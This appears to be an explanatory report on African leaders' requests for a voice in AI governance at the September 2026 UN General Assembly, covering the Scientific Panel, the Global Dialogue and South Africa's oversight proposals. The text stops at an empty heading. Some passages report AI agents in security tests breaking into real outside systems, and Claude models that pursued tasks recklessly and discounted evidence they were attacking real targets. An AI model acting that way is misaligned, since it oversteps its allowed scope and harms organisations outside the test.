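# African leaders' push for a say in AI rules at the September 2026 UN General Assembly

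## How the UN deals with artificial intelligence

At the UN General Assembly in New York in September 2026, African presidents, a vice-president and other representatives asked for a part in making the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and a share of its benefits. They also asked for help building the electricity supply, internet connections, computing power and trained workforce that countries need to use it. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so the United States and China can regulate them through ordinary law in a way that African governments cannot. Every country has an equal vote in the General Assembly, but how much influence that vote gives African countries over AI depends on what the UN has the power to decide.

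### Speeches, resolutions and treaties

All 193 UN member states belong to the General Assembly, and each has one vote. A state can lose its vote if it falls two full years behind on its dues, which is a real risk for poorer members. At the February 2026 meeting where it voted on its new AI panel, the Assembly also noted that Ghana and Togo had paid enough to get back under the limit, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

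Each session of the Assembly lasts a year. The 81st opened on 8 September 2026 and closes on 7 September 2027, with Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh as President. Its theme, according to the United Nations' *81st session* page, is "Restoring Trust, Managing Transformation: A United Nations That Delivers for All".

The general debate comes near the start of the General Assembly's annual session. In 2026 it ran from 22 to 26 September and finished on the 28th, according to the United Nations calendar. Despite the name, there is little debate. Heads of state and government, or ministers in their place, take turns reading statements of what the UN calls their "positions and priorities", and no one proposes a text or votes. Leaders also attend side events and other UN meetings in the surrounding days, known as High-Level Week. New York University's Center on International Cooperation, in *From the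 General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), counted 128 of 194 general debate statements that mentioned AI.

A speech puts a government's position on the record and may show other governments what it will ask for in later negotiations, but it changes nothing by itself. A resolution is a text that the members negotiate and then adopt by vote or by consensus. Under the UN Charter, most resolutions are recommendations, which governments may legally ignore. The exceptions concern the UN's internal affairs, where the Assembly can set the budget, create bodies and appoint people to them. It can therefore set up a panel to study AI, but it cannot order a company to open its models to that panel.

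A treaty is binding, but only on the states that join it, normally by signing and then ratifying it at home. UN members have made no general treaty on AI, and an Assembly majority could not force one on the United States or China. The Security Council, a separate body of fifteen states, can issue orders that every UN member must follow, but the United States and China are among its five permanent members, each of which can veto such orders.

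### The Global Digital Compact

The General Assembly passed its first resolutions devoted to AI in 2024. One, of 21 March, dealt with safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. Another, of 1 July, covered capacity-building, which in UN usage means help for countries that lack the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and regulate a technology. The South Centre, a Geneva policy institute run jointly by developing countries, described these two resolutions as the first truly global efforts towards regulating AI in *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025). The word "regulating" overstates their force, since both were recommendations.

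The UN's present arrangements for AI rest on the *Global Digital Compact*, which its members adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Compact has five objectives. The first four concern internet access, the digital economy, online safety and data. The fifth is to improve the international governance of AI, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use it. In the Compact, governments recognised the need for an approach to AI governance "with the full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries". African leaders who asked for a voice in 2026 were therefore asking for something that all UN members had already endorsed on paper.

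UN members made two concrete commitments on AI in the Compact: to create a scientific panel and to start a regular dialogue among governments. Both ideas came from a temporary expert group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had convened in 2023. The other commitments were less specific. Governments said they would help developing countries to "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems, and they encouraged partnerships to widen access to open models, training data and computing power. They pledged no specific sum for this work. Instead, they stressed investment from companies and philanthropists, and asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways to fund AI capacity-building, taking into account the expert group's proposal for a Global Fund on AI.

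The Compact is part of an Assembly resolution, so it creates no legal duties. It covers only civilian uses of AI. Each government carries it out in line with its "national policies and priorities" and faces no penalty for doing nothing.

UN members agreed to hold a high-level review during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. They asked the Assembly's President to appoint two diplomats during the 81st session to settle with governments how the review will work. The speeches of September 2026 opened the 81st session, so they have some practical bearing on the review.

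### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created both bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325, whose title begins *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks but had not given up its priorities, including capacity-building and a real part in AI processes (United Nations press record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

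The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. They gather and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field. They must give the General Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add shorter briefs on particular themes when they see a need. Their two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, also report to the Assembly in person up to twice a year.

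More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the Panel's 40 places, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General drew up the list, considering expertise, regional balance and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all five of the UN's regional groups, including Africa's, have members. Members serve as individuals, so an African scientist on the Panel does not speak for an African government. Neither states nor UN officials have to approve the Panel's findings.

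The consensus of August 2025 broke down on 12 February 2026, when the list came before the Assembly and the United States objected to the Panel as an overreach by the UN and asked for a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian nominee. The American position was isolated, but the other 72 members neither voted nor abstained, so the result does not show that the whole membership supported the Panel.

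The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). On 21 September, the day before the general debate began, it released its first thematic brief, on the risk of losing human control over AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A breach that summer prompted the brief, when agents being tested at the American company OpenAI got into another company's systems. The Panel released the brief unedited so that leaders would have it during High-Level Week, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

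The Panel cannot make or enforce rules, and it does not advise governments on which rules to adopt. When reporters asked Bengio in July why it made no policy recommendations, he said that doing so would make its work very politicised and "pollute" it (Global Issues, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, 2026). This restraint is useful to governments with few AI specialists of their own, which get the same evidence at the same time as everyone else. Governments decide what to do with the evidence, and the Assembly gave them the Global Dialogue as the place to discuss it.

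### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alternately in Geneva and New York. All member states, companies, academics and civil-society groups may attend. Under resolution 79/325, the agenda includes AI safety, human rights, open-source models, the compatibility of different countries' rules, and gaps in capacity between rich and poor countries. The Panel presents its annual report at the meeting.

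The meeting ends with a summary that the two co-chairs write in their own name. Governments do not negotiate or sign it. The *UN AI Governance* guide from Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that follows internet policy, describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum without binding outputs. The UN also says the Dialogue does not regulate or enforce.

Funding is also limited. The Assembly told the UN Secretariat to support both the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and left travel support for participants from developing countries to voluntary donations. This makes the right to attend less useful to governments that cannot pay for a delegation.

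Guterres and others launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 25 September 2025, during the previous High-Level Week. Its first working session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. At the opening, Guterres said that the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table", according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the session as the first international AI forum with all 193 member states at one table. But the co-chairs' summary reports delegations from 163 countries, along with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary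 finally published*, a notice from CADE, an alliance of civil-society groups. The figure of 163 is the better one to use because it comes from the people who ran the meeting.

In their September 2026 summary, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page sets out. First, AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access to other people's products. Second, gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop and govern AI. Third, human rights, and above all children's safety, matter at every stage of a system's life. Fourth, no government or company can govern AI alone. Few would oppose these points, and they were not put to a vote. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional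 forms of AI governance". An African demand for a say in the rules is part of that disagreement, since it presupposes an institution where African countries could have one.

The second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a more ambitious task. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's President appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs. Besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) treats this as the assignment that will shape the whole year's work. The result will go to the review of the Compact in September 2027. It would not be binding, but it would be the first text from the process that governments themselves had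 agreed on.

The Assembly may also decide at the same review whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue, and on what terms. The current Panel members' appointments run until 11 February 2029, well after the review.

### Africa's own common texts

African governments arrived in New York with three common texts on AI to draw on, none of them a treaty.

The oldest is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The African Union is the continent's intergovernmental organisation, with 55 members, one more than the African Group at the UN. Its Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, endorsed the strategy in Accra in July 2024. The strategy is a policy framework for 2025 to 2030 that guides governments in writing national strategies but does not oblige them to write one. The Union also adopts conventions, which bind the states that ratify them.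 Its convention on cyber security and personal data, adopted in Malabo in 2014, did not enter into force until 2023, when it reached the required fifteen ratifications.

The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence came out of the Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted in Kigali in April 2025. About fifty African governments endorsed it. They declared shared aims for skills, data, computing power and regulation, and announced a plan for an Africa AI Fund with a target of 60 billion dollars. The document is a political declaration, not a decision of an African Union organ.

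The Africa Forward Declaration is the most recent and the least purely African, since leaders adopted it at a summit that Kenya and France co-hosted in Nairobi in May 2026. It covers AI in its section on digital technology. It too is a statement of political intent, with no ratification and no body to enforce it.

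## Which African leaders spoke about AI

Most delegations that spoke in the September 2026 general debate raised AI, including African ones. Kenya asked for African seats where AI rules are made. South Africa and Nigeria wanted international checks on powerful AI, while Seychelles, Namibia and Senegal tied AI rules to development. Rwanda's prime minister and Ghana's president seem to have discussed AI mainly in meetings away from the Assembly podium.

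### The count of 128

Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's President, said as he closed the debate on 28 September that 128 of the 194 delegations had raised AI, compared with five four years earlier. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The low 2022 figure is unsurprising, since that year's debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

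A UN News round-up carried by allAfrica (2026) counts 113 national leaders, 48 ministers and 11 vice-presidents among the speakers. Reports of the count do not divide the 128 speeches that mentioned AI by rank or region, so the African share is unknown. If all 54 African UN members spoke and raised AI as often as everyone else, about 36 of those speeches were African. But the other 140 delegations could have given all 128. A one-sentence mention of AI also counts the same as a detailed proposal.

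Rahman's account of the speeches was close to what African governments were asking for. He said AI governance must address the needs of developing countries and prevent a new divide in which a few countries and companies control the technology.

### The African speakers

The table covers the leaders and ministers from Kenya, Ghana and Rwanda. It lists speeches from the Assembly podium first, then other meetings in New York.

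| Country | Speaker | Office | Date (2026) | Forum | Request on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | William Ruto | President | 23 September | General debate | African seats where AI rules are made |
| Ghana | John Dramani Mahama | President | 24 September | General debate | None reported |
| Rwanda | Justin Nsengiyumva | Prime Minister | 23 September | General debate | None reported |
| Rwanda | Justin Nsengiyumva | Prime Minister | By 25 September | Apparently Unstoppable Africa, a business forum | A part in the AI economy, beyond being a market for it |
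| Ghana | John Dramani Mahama | President | About 22 September | Meetings with other leaders | AI on the agenda; no specific request reported |
| Rwanda | Paula Ingabire | Minister of ICT and Innovation | High-Level Week | Session called "Deploying at Scale in Rwanda" | Wider use of AI and digital services |

These entries rest mainly on press reports and government notices, which are weaker evidence than the texts of the speeches as delivered. The list is also incomplete. The September statements of Egypt, Morocco, Ethiopia, Sierra Leone, Botswana, Malawi and the African Union Commission have not been checked, and any of them may mention AI. South Africa, Nigeria, Seychelles, Namibia and Senegal are missing only because their requests are covered later.

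Nsengiyumva read Rwanda's national statement on 23 September in place of President Paul Kagame. The summary of the statement in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) does not mention AI. According to the summary, the statement dealt with the war in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Nsengiyumva spoke about the threat from the FDLR militia, and backed both the Washington Accords between Rwanda and Congo and the Doha talks between the Congolese government and the AFC/M23 rebels.

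He also spoke about AI to a different audience, apparently at Unstoppable Africa, a yearly business forum held in New York around the time of the general debate. There he set out three questions for judging whether a country is taking part in the AI economy or merely serving as a market for it, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *'A Market, Not a Participant'*. These questions concern who owns AI and earns from it at least as much as who writes the rules. Ingabire did more practical work, joining the session on deploying AI and digital services and signing a cooperation agreement with Jordan on digital transformation.

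Kagame would have been an obvious person to make the African case on AI, because in July he became co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission. His co-chair is Marc Benioff, who runs the American software company Salesforce. The ITU, a UN agency, set up the commission, which has 44 founding members from governments, companies and international organisations, according to a July allAfrica report also headed *Rwanda* (2026).

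**Ghana.** AI does not appear to have been a main theme of Mahama's speech on 24 September. *Mahama at the UN* (Ofoye, 2026), a column in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, lists the speech's subjects as Gaza, Palestine, Cuba, Sudan, slavery, reparations, Africa's minerals, climate finance, debt, global health and reform of the international financial system. It does not list AI, though an opinion column may well skip a passing mention. Ghanaian coverage led with Mahama's demand for equal partnership in place of charity, as in *Africa needs partnership, not charity* (Graphic Online, 2026). Mahama also said that "the world may not transform overnight because of the speeches" made in the Assembly (*What President Mahama said at 81st Session of UNGA*, Graphic Online, 2026).

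Outside the Assembly hall, President Mahama's office was keen to link him with AI. A notice from the Ghanaian presidency, APO Group's *Ghana* (2026), describes him engaging world leaders on trade, AI and "economic turnaround", with a photograph dated 22 September, but mentions no specific request. Earlier in the year, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, he called for alliances to secure ethical AI governance, technology transfer and help with digital skills and institutions. "The digital future must not be the privilege of a few nations," he said there, according to a Ghanaian government report, the Information Services Department's *President Mahama Calls for Ethical AI Governance* (2026). Given his clear interest in the issue, if he did leave it out of his Assembly speech, the most likely reason is that he put other things first.

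**Zimbabwe and South Africa.** President Emmerson Mnangagwa of Zimbabwe called for action on inequality, unsustainable debt and the shortage of development finance. Headlines about his speech don't show whether he also mentioned AI. President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa asked the Assembly to back an International Panel on Inequality. South Africa's request on AI appears in an undated Channel Africa item, *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*, whose headline doesn't name the speaker.

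No prominent African speaker clearly left AI out altogether. Nsengiyumva and Mahama are the most likely to have omitted it from their podium speeches, but both discussed it elsewhere.

### AI beside the Security Council, debt and conflict

News coverage gives a rough idea of how AI ranked among African concerns. *What African Leaders Are Focusing on at UN General Assembly* (allAfrica, 2026), a news collection published on 24 September, the third day of the debate, had eight items, none with AI in the headline. Three concerned the Security Council, where Africa has no permanent seat. Two were about South Africa's proposed inequality panel, one was about debt and one was about the right to development. The last was an essay from the UN Development Programme, which named AI as one of five crises likely to frame the week, along with conflict, debt, climate shocks and a slowing world economy.

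The individual speeches fit the pattern in the headlines, although headlines reflect what editors find newsworthy and half the debate was still to come. Coverage of Ruto's speech led with his complaint that equality "ends at the doors" of the Security Council. Rwanda's national statement was about conflict. Mahama's speech covered debt, and another report that week, Graphic Online's *President Mahama decries debt trap* (2026), described his complaint that Africa pays eight times as much to borrow as the rest of the world.

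Early coverage of AI also included little from African speakers. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of leaders' opening-day remarks on AI quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the presidents of the United States, France, Brazil and South Korea, but no African speaker.

The UN's own programme also gave AI little prominence. Alongside the general debate, the United Nations calendar lists high-level meetings on the right to development, climate action, rising sea levels, pandemics, and the anniversary of the 2001 Durban declaration against racism, but none on AI between 22 and 28 September. The Security Council did schedule a discussion of AI and international security for 23 September, according to Xinhua. Africa had three elected members on the Council in 2026, but none with a veto. African governments' long-standing complaint about the Security Council overlaps with their newer one about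 AI, because a Council seat would give them a say in at least the military and security side of AI.

On this evidence, AI was a secondary theme for African leaders, well behind Security Council reform, debt and conflict. Comparing the full texts could change the exact order but is unlikely to put AI first.

### A campaign or separate speeches

The idea of a common African push comes from a headline in The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* (Kihaki). The newspaper also published the article under a milder headline, *African leaders take digital state agenda to UNGA Summit* (Kihaki). Both versions have the same one-line summary, about leaders taking the continent's "digital transformation agenda" to the UN, with no named speaker or speech. Digital transformation is a much broader subject than AI rules and includes things like online public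 services and training, so the stronger headline is poor evidence of a campaign on AI.

A coordinated campaign would normally leave evidence, such as a joint statement, an agreed demand or a country chosen to speak for the others. On 13 January 2026, for example, the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, gave a single statement at the first informal consultations on the Global Dialogue. No similar statement on AI from the African Group during High-Level Week has come to light.

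The requests also had different aims. International checks on powerful AI would limit what its developers can do. Seats in rule-making bodies would give African governments a vote or a voice, but would not settle how they would use it. Rwanda's prime minister spoke about taking part in the economy, which depends on investment and skills as well as rules. These aims are compatible, but a campaign would probably have put one of them first.

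Several African governments had made similar requests a year earlier. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, a set of daily summaries written partly by AI, records that Mozambique called in September 2025 for Africa to play an active part in defining international standards. It also reports that Nigeria said AI must stand for "Africa included", that Congo wanted investment in AI and other new technologies for developing countries, and that Malawi asked for a global framework to make AI ethical, inclusive and accessible to all nations.

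Leaders outside Africa made similar points, so the overlap among African leaders needs no special explanation. On the first day of the 2026 debate, President Emmanuel Macron of France said every region should develop its own computing power and language models. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea warned that AI would deepen inequality without proper preparation (Xinhua).

African ambassadors coordinate as a group at the UN, partly in private. Their governments had also endorsed common texts on AI, including the African Union's strategy and the Kigali declaration, which speechwriters could draw on. That shared background probably accounts for much of the similarity between the speeches. The evidence best supports reading them as separate speeches with related requests.

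A more organised effort may follow. On 25 September Rwanda formally accepted the 2027 chair of the Group of 77, taking over from Uruguay (allAfrica). The bloc has 134 members, well over half of the Assembly. Rwanda will be chair when the second Global Dialogue meets in May 2027 and when the session that will review the Global Digital Compact opens that September, so an African government will be responsible for coordinating developing countries' position on AI at both.

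## The case for international checks on powerful AI

South Africa made the fullest African case for international checks on powerful AI, but mostly outside the General Assembly. President Cyril Ramaphosa set out detailed proposals at a summit in India nine days before the general debate opened. His ambassador to the UN then asked for something vaguer in an interview, and South Africa's statement to the Assembly seems to have contained neither request. By contrast, Nigeria's Vice-President Kashim Shettima warned against "paranoia" about AI in his address on 24 September and asked for no checks.

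### South Africa's proposals

Ramaphosa spoke to BRICS in New Delhi on 13 September. The group of emerging economies includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, but not the United States. In *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, he said AI could transform medicine, education and agriculture, but that governments should listen to its developers. They were warning of systems that could carry out advanced cyber operations, help people make biological weapons, act on their own, manipulate people and enable mass surveillance. They also warned of lost jobs and, ultimately, of systems that humans might struggle to control.

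Ramaphosa concluded that AI companies should face external checks, audits and government authority, a position he credited to people in the industry such as Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic. He pointed out that aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and banking already work under such oversight. He also concluded that BRICS should set up "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI".

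SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists four further measures he wanted to back up the mechanism: principles of meaningful human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that grow stronger as systems become more capable, and investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies. Sovereign capacity usually means computing power, data and skills under a country's own control. Including it helps address a likely objection from poorer countries, that safety rules could leave them permanently dependent on whoever built powerful AI first.

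The measures on Ramaphosa's list would serve different purposes. Scientists evaluating a model test what it can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Auditors examine the company, including whether it follows its own safety procedures. Incident reports let other people learn what has already gone wrong. Only the stronger safeguards would directly limit what a developer may do. Ramaphosa made his proposal to BRICS, and SAnews, the government news agency, does not report that the other members accepted it, although its headline uses the phrase "global oversight".

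South Africa's request to the UN was much less specific than Ramaphosa's proposals. *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026) reports an interview with Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, South Africa's ambassador to the UN, published on the day the general debate opened. Nkosi wanted a statement to come out of the Assembly "committing the international community to the development of a framework" for governing AI. He said AI could have a "devastating impact" without guardrails, and that technology companies had themselves called for slower development. His reported remarks did not mention audits, independent evaluation or incident reporting, so governments could have agreed to his request without accepting any of Ramaphosa's proposals. South Africa would have had to negotiate any such statement outside the general debate.

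Ramaphosa appears to have said nothing about AI at the Assembly. His recorded message to a side event on 23 September, *UNGA81 International Panel on Inequality High-Level Event*, was about inequality and did not mention AI. The international relations minister, Ronald Lamola, gave the national statement the next day. According to SAnews' *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy* (2026), he said young Africans were ready to play a key role in AI research and innovation, and called for more African participation in AI governance. The agency's other report on the speech, *UN reform critical to restoring trust in multilateralism* (2026), covers the Security Council, conflicts and nuclear disarmament. Neither report mentions the evaluation mechanism or external audits. SAnews had covered Ramaphosa's proposals and Nkosi's request earlier in the month, so it would probably have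 noticed if Lamola had repeated them.

South Africa pushed much harder for its proposed International Panel on Inequality than for its AI oversight proposals. For the panel, it had three partner governments (Brazil, Norway and Spain), a high-level event and an explicit request for an Assembly resolution. None of these is on record for the AI proposals.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Nkosi spoke of "uncontrolled models" and "some rogue behaviour by AI systems" without naming a case. He was probably thinking of a series of incidents that summer in which AI models being tested got into real computer systems outside the test. One of these incidents, at OpenAI, prompted the UN Scientific Panel's brief on loss of control.

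Anthropic disclosed four more incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that they were attacking real systems.

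In these incidents, the models were doing security exercises in which they were meant to attack computers, and human error let them out of the test environment. The incidents show that a developer's mistake can harm an organisation that had no part in the test, but not that AI systems will try to escape human control in ordinary use. They also make the case for audits more concrete, because an outside auditor could check whether a test environment is sealed off.

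Several top AI executives had also publicly called for a global slow-down by the time Ramaphosa spoke, according to allAfrica's *Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements, Echoing Developers* (2026), a report from the South African newspaper Daily Maverick.

### The argument for outside checks

Neither Ramaphosa nor Nkosi set out a formal argument, but their remarks fit together into one with four premises:

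1. Some of the most serious risks from AI cross borders.
2. The companies that build the most powerful systems warn of these risks themselves.
3. A company should not be the only judge of whether its own system is safe.
4. Countries that have no such companies face the risks too.

If all four are true, it seems reasonable for people outside the companies to examine the systems, and for those examiners to answer to more countries than the ones where the developers are based.

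Some of the risks on Ramaphosa's list cross borders. Criminals can attack a South African hospital's computers from almost anywhere, and an engineered disease would spread beyond the country where someone released it. Others, such as AI-based mass surveillance, are more domestic. A government usually carries out surveillance on its own territory, and its own courts or parliament could stop it. Job losses are somewhere in between, because a foreign company may use AI to replace call-centre workers in Africa, but retraining those workers is a national task. The case for international checks is strongest for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. An international body that dealt only with those three would be easier to justify than one responsible for the whole list.

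The developers' warnings deserve some weight because a company that calls its own technology dangerous invites regulation and may frighten customers. It may also have commercial reasons for the warning, which advertises how powerful the technology is and could lead to audits that a large company can afford more easily than a small rival. Those motives do not make the warnings false, and after the summer's incidents governments no longer had to rely on predictions alone. But a developer can accept oversight without accepting international oversight. The "government authority" that Ramaphosa said people in the industry wanted could mean only the authority of the developer's own government.

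The hardest premise to dispute is that companies should not judge themselves. A developer that finds a serious fault just before a release loses money if it delays, and it also decides how serious the fault is. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point when he opened the general debate, saying the danger was "technology without accountability: capability without oversight", as Channel Africa reports. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted countries to "build the capacity to audit these models" and stop depending on a few private companies, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

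Ramaphosa's comparisons with other industries are a better argument for outside oversight than for international inspection. National authorities certify aircraft, approve medicines and supervise banks. International bodies in these fields mostly agree on standards, and the UN's aviation agency audits governments' oversight of their airlines but does not inspect the planes itself. Nuclear power comes closest to what South Africa seems to want, because the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into countries. But their main job is to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license the reactors and enforce safety rules.

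Aircraft inspectors can draw on decades of crash investigations and agreed tests, but nobody has an equally settled test for whether an AI system would escape human control, and much of the expertise needed to develop one is inside AI companies. This is a reason to start with scientific evaluation, as Ramaphosa proposed, before giving anyone the power to approve or ban models. It also means early evaluations could miss dangerous behaviour.

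Guterres told the Assembly that power increasingly depends on data, computing capacity and algorithms, and that this power is "highly-concentrated" (Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*). African governments without leading developers in their countries can still regulate how people use AI at home, and a few could perhaps bargain with companies that want customers there. Neither would protect them if someone abroad attacked them using a model their laws do not cover. A country can therefore have a strong interest in having such models inspected, but paying for inspections may not be the best use of its money. A government with few specialists might get more protection from securing its hospitals, banks and power stations than from helping to run a global evaluation body.

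The hardest part of the argument is showing why outside checks on AI companies should be international. If the United States and China each regulated their own companies well, other countries would get much of the benefit without needing their own inspectors. The case for an international body depends on doubting that the two governments will do this, or that they would give enough weight to harm abroad. There is some reason for doubt, because a national regulator answers to its own government and public and may tolerate a risk that falls mainly on foreigners. President Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Global Times. That gives other governments a reason to want international checks, but it also suggests that Washington would put little pressure on American companies to submit to them.

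### Nigeria's argument against fear

Shettima delivered Nigeria's address on behalf of President Bola Tinubu (Oduah, 2026, *Tinubu’s address at the 81st UN General Assembly*). Its passage on AI takes up two paragraphs of the text in Premium Times (2026, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly*).

Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He argued that whether an invention does good or harm depends on its purpose and its users' judgement. He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. People can use AI to wage war or to improve healthcare, education, agriculture, government and the economy. He attributed much of the anxiety about AI to "the distrust we have allowed to grow among us".

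In the second paragraph, Shettima listed what Nigeria is investing in, including broadband, digital public infrastructure, research institutions and technology businesses. He also made the passage's only request, which was for partnership. He invited the world to work with Nigeria's "inventive, resourceful and enterprising young people" to direct AI towards human advancement and away from destruction. His requests for technology transfer and capacity building came in the part of the speech about climate change.

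The press coverage of Nigeria's address is slightly misleading. NigerianEye's *AI safety, climate finance, UNSC seat… key takeaways from Nigeria’s UNGA address* (2026) puts "AI safety" first in its headline, but introduces the passage as Nigeria pushing back against fear-mongering. NigerianEye's fuller report, *Shettima at UNGA* (2026), covers the speech through its closing lines and mentions no other request on AI. Nigeria had asked for more a year earlier, when Shettima called for a "dedicated initiative" to close the global digital divide, according to TVC News' *Nigeria demands Security Council seat global debt action at UNGA 80*.

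Nigeria's argument is a reasonable warning against rules based on fear alone, but it does little to weaken South Africa's case. Surgeons must qualify and hold a licence before operating, so the knife comparison arguably supports some oversight of dangerous tools. A knife also does nothing until a person picks it up, whereas in the summer's incidents AI agents took harmful steps that their testers had not intended. Distrust between governments can be an obstacle to inspections, but it can also be a reason for them, since inspections let governments check what they would otherwise have to take on trust.

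Elsewhere in the address, Shettima said that terrorism, organised crime, cyberattacks and illicit finance exploit gaps between countries' responses. South Africa could have used the same reasoning for AI. Nigeria did not apply it to AI, so the passage does not show that Nigeria supports international AI inspections. The two governments agree that countries should not be guided by fear. Ramaphosa told BRICS that "we should therefore neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly".

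### Who would inspect, with what powers and at whose cost

South Africa has not said who would carry out the evaluations. A BRICS body could not compel American companies to cooperate. It could test their public products as any customer can, and it could more closely examine models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), including models from several Chinese developers. But the summer's break-ins happened during companies' own tests, which an evaluator limited to public models would not have seen.

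BRICS also includes China, which has leading AI companies. Ramaphosa called for "independent" evaluation, but other countries would trust the findings only if the evaluators were independent of governments as well as companies. The membership rules of the UN's Scientific Panel partly protect its independence. The Panel does not test models, so a new evaluation body could supply it with evidence. Ramaphosa did not say whether he wanted the two to work together.

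Some people would rather start with willing countries than wait for the United States. In *World leaders vow to tackle AI threat*, an opinion article written with Claire Melamed, Joyini (2026) takes the Assembly week as a sign that the world cannot wait for powerful countries to act. A group of willing countries could agree on test methods and share incident reports fairly quickly, but to see the most powerful models before release, it would still need consent from the AI companies or help from the companies' home governments.

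Nkosi's reported call for a "framework" is compatible with several approaches. Guterres proposed a multilateral risk-management framework backed by independent oversight. Channel Africa reports that Singapore raised the possibility of a dedicated AI institution and a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and usually leaves the details to later agreements. It also reports that Türkiye supported an international legal framework and that Britain preferred global principles and standards.

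The powers are just as unclear. Mandatory incident reporting requires a law that sets out which incidents count as serious, who receives the reports and what happens to a company that hides an incident. If safeguards are to get stronger as AI becomes more capable, someone has to measure capability and decide when a model has crossed a threshold. If the evaluation mechanism made that decision, it would be acting as a regulator as well as a scientific body. Ramaphosa did not say whether the mechanism could delay a release, or how inspectors would protect trade secrets and findings that could help an attacker.

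In his Assembly speech, Lamola cited South Africa's voluntary dismantling of its nuclear weapons programme as proof that "credible and verifiable nuclear disarmament is achievable" with political will. He did not connect this with AI, but the example is relevant to the question of inspectors' powers. International inspectors could check the dismantling in the 1990s because the South African government opened its sites and records to them. An AI inspector would need similar cooperation from companies whose most valuable assets are secret, and from governments that see those companies as a source of national power.

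Ramaphosa did not say where the money would come from either. Evaluating powerful models requires a lot of computing power and specialists whom AI companies can usually pay more than a public body can. Member governments could share the cost, but the largest contributors might then expect the most influence. Developers could pay fees, as drug companies do for reviews of new medicines in the United States, but a BRICS body would have no way to collect them from American firms. The fourth measure on Ramaphosa's list, investment in developing countries' own AI capacity, would probably cost far more than the inspections.

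## The case for African seats where AI rules are made

South Africa's proposals do not specify who would write the rules that inspectors apply. Some African officials and researchers argue that African governments should help write these rules, because rules made without their input lack legitimacy and fit African conditions badly. President William Ruto of Kenya made a similar argument about the Security Council and global finance in his speech on 23 September, but reports of the speech contain nothing about AI.

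### Ruto's speech

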